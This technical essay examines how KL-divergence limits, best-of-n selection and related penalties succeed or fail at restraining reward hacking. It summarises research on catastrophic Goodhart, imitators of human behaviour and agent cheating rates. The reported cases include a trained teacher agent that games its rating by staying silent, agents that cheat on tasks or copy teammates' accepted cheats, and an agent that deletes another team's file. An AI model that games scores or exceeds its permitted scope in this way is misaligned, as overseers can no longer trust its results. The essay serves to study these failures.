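### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The KL bound limits how often a search returns an exploit, but not how high the exploit scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where a few outputs have enormous errors in their scores. They write the score as true quality plus error and ask whether a small KL divergence from the base keeps the score a reliable measure of quality. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

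A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues' construction takes the base distribution of scores and raises the probability of exceeding some high threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side. Every score above the threshold is at least t, so these runs add at least c to the average. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

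(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t))

With an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the KL divergence stays proportional to c. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold t rises, but the gain in average score does not. If c grows slowly with t, the gain becomes unlimited.

For example, suppose the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and that high scores come from error rather than quality. The average base score is then 1.5.

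| Threshold | Share of runs above it | KL divergence, in nats | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 150,000 |

As the search gets closer to the base, its average score rises. True quality barely changes, because almost every run is an ordinary base sample and the exceptional ones score highly only because of errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true quality has a light tail, its average can't rise above the base level as the KL divergence approaches zero. They use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this result, in which the score rises without limit but true quality doesn't improve. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

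The search in the last row produces an exploit in only one run in 10,000, so it does not contradict the KL bound. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what exploits do. If each one merely wastes a run, 9,999 runs in 10,000 are as good as before, though the average score would make the search look like a huge success. If harm grows with the size of the error, the average harm grows too. A limit of k nats on max-divergence would limit this growth, because a search could then raise the average of a nonnegative score to at most e^k times its base value. The search in the last row has a max-divergence of 53 nats.

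Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training with a KL penalty will find such a search, because many different policies do well on the penalized objective and the one that training reaches depends on the details of training. They think score and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, possibly along with true quality.

The positive result requires both quality and error to have light tails. A small KL divergence then permits only a small rise in the average. If error is also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the quality of the best policy rise without limit. The tails matter in the same way for a quantilizer that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. Raising the threshold improves quality indefinitely if errors are independent and light-tailed (the exact condition is slightly stricter), but if errors are sufficiently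 heavy-tailed, quality falls back toward the base average, so a very selective quantilizer would gain nothing.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real scoring models violate it. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling outputs have any errors. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large errors, and further selection never makes the outputs excellent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline under optimization even though scoring models appear to have light tails.

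Kwa and colleagues examined two open scoring models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, to find out whether their scores have light or heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which is closer to how people use Starling. The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

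Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the study also included a direct search for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string found had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under the Llama model. A policy that returned this string in 1% of runs and an ordinary Llama text otherwise would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would be less than 0.03 above that of ordinary Llama text. For these two models, keeping only ordinary Llama texts that score above a threshold would raise the average score far more at the same divergence.

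The evidence covers only two old scoring models, and with more than 10^2000 possible strings, a better search might have found something worse. Other scores could also be heavy-tailed, such as profit from trading shares, because financial returns have heavy tails. Capping the score rules out the construction, but capped rewards would also give a trading program no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

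### What surprisal can rule out

Surprisal offers one guarantee, that an output with surprisal below log(1/b) can't be an exploit. Since b is the total base probability of all exploits, no single exploit can have a base probability above b. An output with surprisal below log(1/b) has p(x) > b, which rules it out.

This certificate gives certainty about the returned output, not a probability averaged over runs, and it holds for any search, whatever its objective and however strong its optimization. For a deterministic search, it agrees with the two-label inequality for KL divergence, because such a search returns an exploit either always or never, and always returning one requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/b).

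With b = 10^-6 the cutoff is 13.8 nats, so almost no useful text as long as a paragraph qualifies for the certificate, though a one-word answer to a factual question might. At 1 nat per token, a text exceeds the cutoff after 14 tokens. Even at 0.18 nats per token, the lowest rate that Yang and colleagues measured at the start of a reply, it exceeds the cutoff after 77 tokens.

A surprisal above the cutoff doesn't guarantee that an output is an exploit or that it is honest. An output with a surprisal of 14 nats could be an exploit, and one with 5,000 nats could be honest. In the example with a million plans, exploits have a total probability of 2^-16, so the cutoff is 16 bits, but every plan has a surprisal of 20 bits. The certificate therefore clears none of the plans, even though more than a million of them are honest.

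Grouping outputs by plan can help when a plan's wording does not affect whether it is an exploit. One can then add up the probabilities of all the plan's wordings and compare the total with b. One can estimate that total by drawing base samples and counting how many propose the plan. If exploits really are as rare as one in a million, a plan that appears in one sample out of a thousand would pass easily. Best-of-n with a few thousand samples could still return such a plan, but a much harder search is useful mainly for finding plans that the base almost never proposes, and those can't pass.

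## When exploits are not rare under the base model

The guarantees so far are useful only if b, the chance that a base sample is an exploit, is small. For example, the upper bound of nb on the chance that best-of-n returns an exploit is uninformative once b reaches 1/n. But b may not be small, because a model that imitates people can give noticeable probability to things no person would do, and many current models cheat fairly often without any selection.

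### Imitating people in unfamiliar situations

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the first problem. It considers an agent that learns to collect reward under a limit on its KL divergence from a base policy. Ideally, the base policy would be the behavior of people trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes. Nobody can write down the probabilities of those people's actions, so developers use a model that has learned to predict what they would do.

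An agent can have a small KL divergence from the model but a large one from the people the model imitates. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the model gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence of the person from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model appears to imitate the person very well. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button.

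The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It gives every program that might be producing the person's actions a starting weight of 2^-length, with length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. As it observes the person's actions, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

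The theorem applies when an event E has just happened for the first time. Let U be the function that the agent maximizes, with values between 0 and 1, and let v be any value below the best achievable one, as the imitator predicts the environment. Then some policy achieves more than v with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something, h is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The program needs v × h to know when its search for a good policy can stop. (The printed theorem divides the sum by log 2, which makes it slightly looser than the bound its proof gives.)

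For each program the imitator considers, the proof constructs a variant that behaves identically until E first happens, then switches to the high-reward policy. The switch adds at most Δ bits of code, so the variant's starting weight is at least 2^-Δ times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data before then does not change the ratio of their weights. Together, the variants therefore hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight when E happens. After E, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

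So no log-ratio exceeds Δ bits. This bounds the max-divergence as well as the KL divergence, so switching to the max-divergence, the stricter measure, would not help. If the policy is deterministic, the surprisal of its actions is also at most Δ bits, however many steps it takes. The people it imitates might never behave this way, but the imitator gives the behavior a probability of at least 2^-Δ.

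More training data barely helps, because the data affect Δ only by changing h and which events are still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, after an imitator has observed 734,912,655 steps, step one billion is still unprecedented, and a very short program can recognize it. An agent can copy the imitator until such an event, which adds no KL divergence, and then deviate by as much as the KL limit allows.

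The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues think plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward. They call d small, but code for a policy search and Bayes' rule could well take hundreds of bits, and a budget of 20 nats is only 29 bits. The result matters more for penalties per token, because an allowance of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits, over a million tokens.

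### A teacher who says nothing

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the agent's base model. Another program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

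The usual constant penalty on KL divergence worked badly. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty had little effect on its behavior, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped it from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode, which it could distribute over the episode in any way.

With 20 nats of KL divergence allowed, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies take few tokens, so the teacher could collect this reward many times in one episode. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, more of them are likely under the base model. With 10 nats,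 the teacher also tended toward silence but maintained it less reliably.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained base model the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% with the 10-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length without raising the total KL budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10, but they should have become less frequent if the behavior depended on divergence per token. A developer who reports only KL per token could therefore miss a complete change in behavior.

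A policy that nearly always does something with a probability of e^-10 under the base model, about 1 in 22,000, has a KL divergence of roughly 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverges more from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that imitates them, but nobody counted such conversations. The experiment also tests only part of the theory. The theorem's policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward, whereas silence is simple without any search and happened to get high reward.

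### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations remain, and they assign probabilities of 0, 1% and 2% to pressing the button. The imitator then has a 0% chance of pressing it and a 98% chance of not pressing it. The remaining 2% is the chance that it asks a person for help.

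If the correct explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL limit based on the imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person. A large enough set contains the correct explanation with any desired probability below 1, provided that explanation is among the imitator's initial candidates. The chance that the imitator asks for help approaches zero over time.

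The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. They suggest that a group of models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all omit the same explanation. The agent would also need people available to answer its questions, and it might have to give up some of the unusual strategies that make a superhuman agent valuable.

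### Cheating without any selection

We don't need a theorem about unprecedented events to explain a high rate of exploits in today's models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using.

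OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The surprisal of the event "this run cheats" is −log₂ 0.008, or 7.0 bits, for the first and 0.67 bits for the second. If a cheat always outscores honest work, best-of-n returns one whenever any of its n runs cheats:

| Model | Cheating rate | Surprisal of cheating, in bits | Best-of-10 returns a cheat | Best-of-100 returns a cheat |
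|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7.0 | 7.7% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.6 | 34% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.6 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.67 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. In the million-plan example, where one plan in 65,536 is an exploit, a search would need about 53,000 samples to reach the same 55%.

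The table uses one cheating rate per model for every task, but the published rates are averages over 25 scenarios. In the most uneven case, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Best-of-100 would then almost always return a cheat in that one scenario, for an average of 4% across all 25 instead of 55%. The true average is probably between these two figures, and the rate for any particular task could be far from the average.

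The rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate of 4.1%. Under the table's assumptions, best-of-10 would return a cheat 11% of the time at the low end and 56% at the high end.

Runs are not independent when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If cheats always win, this need not change the table's figures, because the first cheat already decides the outcome. But cheating can carry over to the next task. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had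 seen only an empty record.

The assumption that cheats always win is the least realistic. Many tests are pass-or-fail, and on those tests cheats win only in proportion to their share of the passing runs. Suppose 0.8% of runs pass by cheating. If another 50% pass honestly, 1.6% of passing runs are cheats. If the task is so hard that only 1% pass honestly, 44% of passing runs are cheats. The same cheating rate is therefore much more dangerous on hard tasks, where people have the most reason to use a large n.

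*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. If every task and model were like the average, drawing attempts until one passes would return a cheat more than a third of the time.

However, a measured cheating rate isn't always the same as b. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any step outside a task's permitted scope as cheating, and an agent can take such a step without scoring well. In 475 runs of each model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

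### A common event with an improbable text

An exploit can be common even though every text that carries it out is extremely improbable. For an exploit x,

surprisal of x = surprisal of "some exploit" + surprisal of x among exploits

Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.2 nats each, for a total of 400 nats, or 577 bits. If the agent is GPT-6.2 Astra and it cheated, 7 of those bits come from the fact that it cheated, and the other 570 from the particular cheat and how the agent carried it out. A few extra lines of text can add more than 7 bits, so the total is almost no evidence of whether the agent cheated.

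For Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheating is less surprising than honest work (0.67 bits compared with 1.43). A monitor that flags high surprisal would therefore flag honest runs, even if it could measure the surprisal of the event itself. The certificate based on low surprisal also fails, because it would clear only an output with a base probability above 62.8%.

### Which base to use

The figures for the models in the table use the released, tuned version of each model as the base. This is the natural choice for best-of-n, because the search samples from that model, but it leaves out the effect of tuning. Suppose the original pretrained model, which only predicts text, would cheat once in a million runs, and tuning raised this to 0.8%. Tuning has then made cheating 8,000 times as likely, a log-ratio of 13 bits. Best-of-100 raises the rate further, from 0.8% to 55%, which adds 6.1 bits, and measuring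 from the tuned model counts only these 6.1 bits.

Tuning can lower b too, but ordinary reinforcement learning does this less and less efficiently. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. In their small test with two-token replies, standard methods quickly made offensive words less likely and then made little further progress. Adding a second model to find low-scoring outputs made offensive words much rarer still, with almost the same average reward. This works for bad outputs that score low, but an exploit scores well, so the same training would make it more common.

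Measuring the divergence from the pretrained model includes the effect of tuning, but it also includes harmless changes, such as learning to answer questions in a helpful format. A pretrained model may also complete difficult tasks honestly only rarely, in which case any useful agent has to move far from it.

The base distribution also depends on the prompt. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and added explicit consequences, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. This adds about 2 bits to the surprisal of cheating, which a search with roughly four times as many samples would cancel out. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. Critics of optimization power raised the same difficulty about default distributions, but here the choice of default also changes how common exploits are.

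Human behavior is in principle the most attractive base for ruling out actions that people would never take, because any finite KL divergence from it excludes them completely. But people do cheat on some tests, so this base does not protect against exploits that people also use. Nobody can calculate the probability that a person would have produced a long agent run, and estimating it with a model trained on human behavior brings back the problem that Cohen and colleagues identified.

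## Experiments that penalize or track each quantity

The KL penalty that developers use in training doesn't change which candidate best-of-n selects, because the whole search has a single KL divergence and subtracting it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. A penalty on individual candidates needs a quantity that differs between them, and surprisal is the obvious choice.

### Subtracting surprisal from the score

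Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper with the 128 Broadway replies, tried this. Their rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

score(x) − β × surprisal(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They call the subtracted surprisal a KL divergence, as in the Broadway example. With β = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β the score stops mattering, and the rule returns the most probable candidate.

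The experiments tested values of β from 0.000001 to 20 on replies from Mistral 7B and the 3-billion-parameter Dolly. The penalty clearly helped Dolly when either of two related scoring models, SHP-Large or SHP-XL, was used to choose the reply. In the other cases it did about as well as best-of-n, and the results depended heavily on β.

Ichihara and colleagues compared this penalty with several others, including one on the KL divergence of a whole output distribution. Mistral 7B wrote 128 replies to each prompt, and five proxy scoring models took turns choosing among them. A sixth model, Eurus-RM-7B, served as the "gold" standard and compared each method's choice with that of best-of-128, with ties counting as half a win. Ichihara and colleagues tuned β on separate prompts, trying values from 0.0001 to 20. These are the win rates, in percent, on the 805 test prompts of AlpacaFarm, a collection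 of everyday instructions:

| Method | OASST | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-128 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| One random reply | 20.5 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| Surprisal penalty | 47.7 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| Distribution-level KL penalty | 12.6 | 20.9 | 18.7 | 28.0 | 4.7 |
| Penalty on short replies | 52.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
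| Penalty on unusual meaning | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 49.9 |

The surprisal penalty never beat best-of-n on this dataset. With the two SHP models, it did worse than picking a reply at random, both on this dataset and on the other two, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness. In all fifteen combinations of dataset and proxy, the best β was 0.0001, the weakest penalty Ichihara and colleagues tried.

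Even β = 0.0001 was probably too strong a penalty for the SHP models, whose scores lie between 0 and 1. It takes 0.1 points from a reply with 1,000 nats more surprisal, and surprisals in the Broadway example varied by about that much. With PairRM the win rate was 50.0% on all three datasets, as one would expect if the penalty almost never changed the choice. The range from 26.2% to 50.0% may therefore reflect the scale of the scores more than the effect of surprisal. Jinnai and colleagues, who allowed penalties a hundred times weaker, did not find such large losses.

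The probability that Mistral gave a reply correlated with the reply's length at between −0.85 and −0.92, depending on the dataset, so penalizing surprisal mostly means preferring short replies. Probability correlated much more weakly with the gold score, at −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, −0.10 on helpfulness and 0.09 on harmlessness, so preferring probable replies was unlikely to improve quality.

The length term that did slightly better instead penalizes shorter replies more. It subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, so with β = 20 a 10-token reply loses 2 points and a 200-token reply loses 0.1. Its advantage on AlpacaFarm is small. With 805 prompts and no ties, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, although frequent ties would reduce this.

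Most penalties also had little to fix in this experiment, because best-of-128 already beat a random reply in fourteen of the fifteen combinations, often by a wide margin. The exception was SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, where its ranking of the replies had a correlation of only 0.09 with the gold ranking. A random reply won 52.7% of comparisons with best-of-128 there. Replies chosen with the surprisal penalty won 46.9%, those chosen with the penalty on short replies won 54.8%, and those chosen with the penalty on unusual meaning won 62.2%.

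### A KL penalty that did worse than random sampling

On AlpacaFarm, the distribution-level penalty had win rates of 4.7% to 28.0%. These low rates are not decisive evidence against KL divergence, because the penalty also lost to random sampling for three of the five proxies, which a working KL penalty should not do.

The penalty is meant to find the output distribution q with the highest value of

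average score − β × KL(q‖p)

The solution reweights the base distribution by score:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(score(x)/β)

As β grows, q approaches the base distribution and the search becomes random sampling. As β approaches zero, q concentrates on the highest-scoring output, so a search over 128 candidates becomes best-of-128. Tuning β over a wide enough range can give either result, so apart from tuning errors, the win rate should be at least as high as the better of the two, which is 50% on AlpacaFarm.

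One likely mistake is to count the base probability twice. The 128 candidates are sampled from the base, so probable kinds of reply already turn up more often among them, and the correct weight for each candidate is exp(score/β) alone. If someone also multiplies by p(x), and two candidates with equal scores have surprisals of 200 and 210 nats, the first gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of the second, although each appeared once in the sample. With this extra factor, a very large β no longer gives random sampling, because the search nearly always returns the most probable candidate.

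Ichihara and colleagues' formula includes the model's probability, even though it is used only to choose among replies drawn from that model. They also blame the poor results on the weak correlation between the model's probabilities and the gold scores, which would matter only if those probabilities influenced the choice. But they do not explain how they computed the weights. The instructions for *Regularized Best-of-N*, CyberAgentAILab's public code for the paper by Jinnai and colleagues, cover the surprisal penalty but not the one Ichihara and colleagues use.

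Double counting cannot be the whole explanation. With p(x) in the weights, the logarithm of a candidate's weight is (score − β × surprisal) / β, plus a constant. At β = 0.0001, a lead of 0.001 in the penalized score makes one candidate 22,000 times as likely as another. The method should therefore almost always return the same reply as the surprisal penalty, which won 47.7% of comparisons with OASST as the proxy. However, its reported win rate is 12.6%, and tuning selected β = 20, the strongest penalty available. Without p(x) in the weights, β = 0.0001 would give nearly the same choices as best-of-128.

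Neither reading of the formula reproduces the published results. A numerical error may be the cause, because dividing a score of 1 by 0.0001 gives 10,000, and double-precision arithmetic cannot represent the exponential of anything above about 709. Whatever the cause, the figures are not good evidence about KL divergence.

Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the candidates with weights exp(score/β), avoids the double counting. Aminian and colleagues found that it suffers less from over-optimization than ordinary best-of-n, especially when the proxy is poor. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If scores are expressed as percentiles of the base, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within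 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. It therefore closely approximates the ideal KL penalty without using the probability of any text.

### The errors that each penalty guards against

Ichihara and colleagues justify these penalties with a theorem about errors in the score. Suppose an adversary can lower the score of each output x by an amount e(x), as long as

Σ p(x) × exp(e(x)/β) ≤ 1

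The adversary can make a large reduction only where the base probability is small. Under this limit, the most it can lower a search's average score is exactly β × KL(q‖p). Maximizing the penalized score therefore maximizes the average score that remains after the worst error the limit allows.

For a search that always returns one output x, the adversary does best by using the entire allowance on that output. The limit then becomes p(x) × exp(e(x)/β) ≤ 1, so the largest reduction is β times the surprisal of x. This is the surprisal penalty, which guards against a scoring error that affects only one exact wording.

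Real flaws are seldom so specific. For example, a test that accepts a lookup table in place of a compiler will accept it with any variable names. If all exploits together have base probability b and the score overrates them all equally, the same limit allows an error of at most β log(1/b). For exploits that make up one in a million base samples, this is 13.8β. The surprisal penalty would subtract 200β from the score of any text with a surprisal of 200 nats, whether or not it is an exploit.

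The penalty on unusual meaning subtracts β times a reply's average dissimilarity to the other candidates, which a separate model measures by comparing their meanings. The corresponding theorem assumes that the errors in two replies' scores can differ only as much as the replies differ in meaning, so two phrasings of one plan must have nearly the same error. This assumption is more plausible than the previous one, and it may help explain the 62.2% win rate with the worst proxy. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether the errors of real scoring models satisfy either assumption.

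### Whether KL divergence predicts the turning point

Other experiments track KL divergence during a search or during training to see when true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. They trained small proxies on a large gold model's labels and optimized against the proxies. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the improvement in true quality:

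best-of-n: d × (A − B × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (A − B × log d)

Each method has its own values of A and B, which change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Under best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = A/(2B) and then falls. The decline is more gradual under reinforcement learning because log d grows much more slowly than d. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different true quality, depending on the method and the proxy.

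Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It made true quality level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the quality was about the same as without the penalty. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training sooner, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Khalaf and colleagues explain why true quality under best-of-n so often has a single peak as n grows. They place each output at its percentile among base scores, as in the interval construction behind the best-of-n formula. Raising n slightly moves probability from percentiles below e^(−1/n) to those above it. At n = 100, this threshold is close to the 99th percentile. True quality rises as long as the average quality of outputs above the threshold, suitably weighted, exceeds that of outputs below it, and peaks when the two averages are equal.

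The "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that as n grows, average true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on the true quality at each percentile of the proxy score, and KL divergence contains no information about that.

The million plans can show where the peak falls. Suppose an honest plan's quality is the fraction of plans it outscores, and an exploit's quality is zero. If exploits make up a fraction b of the plans and have the highest scores, the average quality under best-of-n is very nearly

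n/(n + 1) × (1 − b)^(n+1)

The first factor rises with n because the search finds better honest plans, while the second falls because the search finds more exploits. The product peaks when n is about 1/√b, or 256 for b = 2^-16.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | Chance of an exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.02% | 0.941 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.39% | 0.992 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.55% | 0.984 |
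| 65,536 | 10.09 | 63% | 0.368 |

The KL divergence at the peak is about ½ log(1/b) − 1 nats. If exploits were a hundred times rarer, the peak would move from 4.55 nats to about 6.85, so a KL divergence of 6 nats would be below the peak instead of past it. Exploits begin before the peak. By n = 256 the search already returns one in about 0.4% of runs, but the improvement in honest plans has made up for it. If an exploit could do serious harm rather than just being useless, the best n would be smaller.

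In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues controlled how common the proxy score's flaw was. Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, wrote 60,000 replies to a single prompt. The proxy score equalled the true score except in a chosen top percentage of replies, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. With the flaw confined to the top 5%, a well-chosen soft best-of-n had about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. Best-of-50 has a KL divergence of only 2.9 nats, but it picks a reply from the top 5% in 92% of runs.

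Khalaf and colleagues then used real scoring models. A dataset supplied 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts, and a model trained on human preferences provided the true scores. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased, and a suitable n or temperature avoided the decline. When more selection by a proxy always lowers true quality, the best choice is not to select at all.

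The method needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting, but it does not need any output's probability under the language model. This is consistent with the two-stage argument about searches that select by score alone. However, true scores are hard to obtain, and the sample can miss rare exploits.

### Chi-squared divergence and visited states

KL divergence did not do best in every comparison with other divergences either. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied language models trained on human feedback, and agents that take many actions in succession in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood-sugar regulation. They require a proxy to correlate with true reward under a base policy, and they call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than under that policy.

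In the traffic simulation, the goal is for a few self-driving cars to improve the flow of traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated in ordinary driving, but optimizing for speed can break that correlation. For instance, a car that blocked a slip road might keep speeds high on the motorway while the drivers behind it waited.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and the argument shows why chi-squared divergence is the natural choice. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the base, and let r be their correlation. One can then write

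proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where, under the base, the error has average 0 and standard deviation 1 and does not correlate with true reward. Optimization may favour outputs with large errors, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error it reaches is at most √χ². Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

A higher correlation shrinks the subtracted term, so a better proxy allows more optimization. The heavy-tailed examples of Kwa and colleagues show that no similar bound holds with KL divergence.

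Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 with true reward. Using Mroueh's formula for the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, the bound guarantees an improvement for two to five samples but not for six or more. If true reward were also normal and the error were independent of it, true reward would keep rising with n, but the bound must also cover cases where the error includes an exploit.

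In the experiments, chi-squared penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the chosen strength. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar recommendation for searches that do not train the model. According to Aminian and colleagues, the paper proves that best-of-n over-optimizes when n is large and the scoring model has a fixed error, and it proposes a method based on chi-squared divergence instead.

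The choice of what to compare mattered more consistently than the choice of divergence. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared how often the agent and the base policy visit each state and take each action there, and this gave higher true reward in every environment. They could not calculate these frequencies directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and used it to estimate the divergence.

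A random walk shows how the two penalties can differ. Suppose the base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and an agent steps right 60% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.02 nats per step. After 400 steps, though, the agent has gone right 240 times on average, and the base policy would go right at least that many times in fewer than one run in 20,000. If the proxy has a flaw that matters only that far to the right, a penalty on visited states discourages going there much more strongly than a penalty computed separately for each step. A search that returns one complete text in reply to a prompt has only one step, so the two penalties don't differ.
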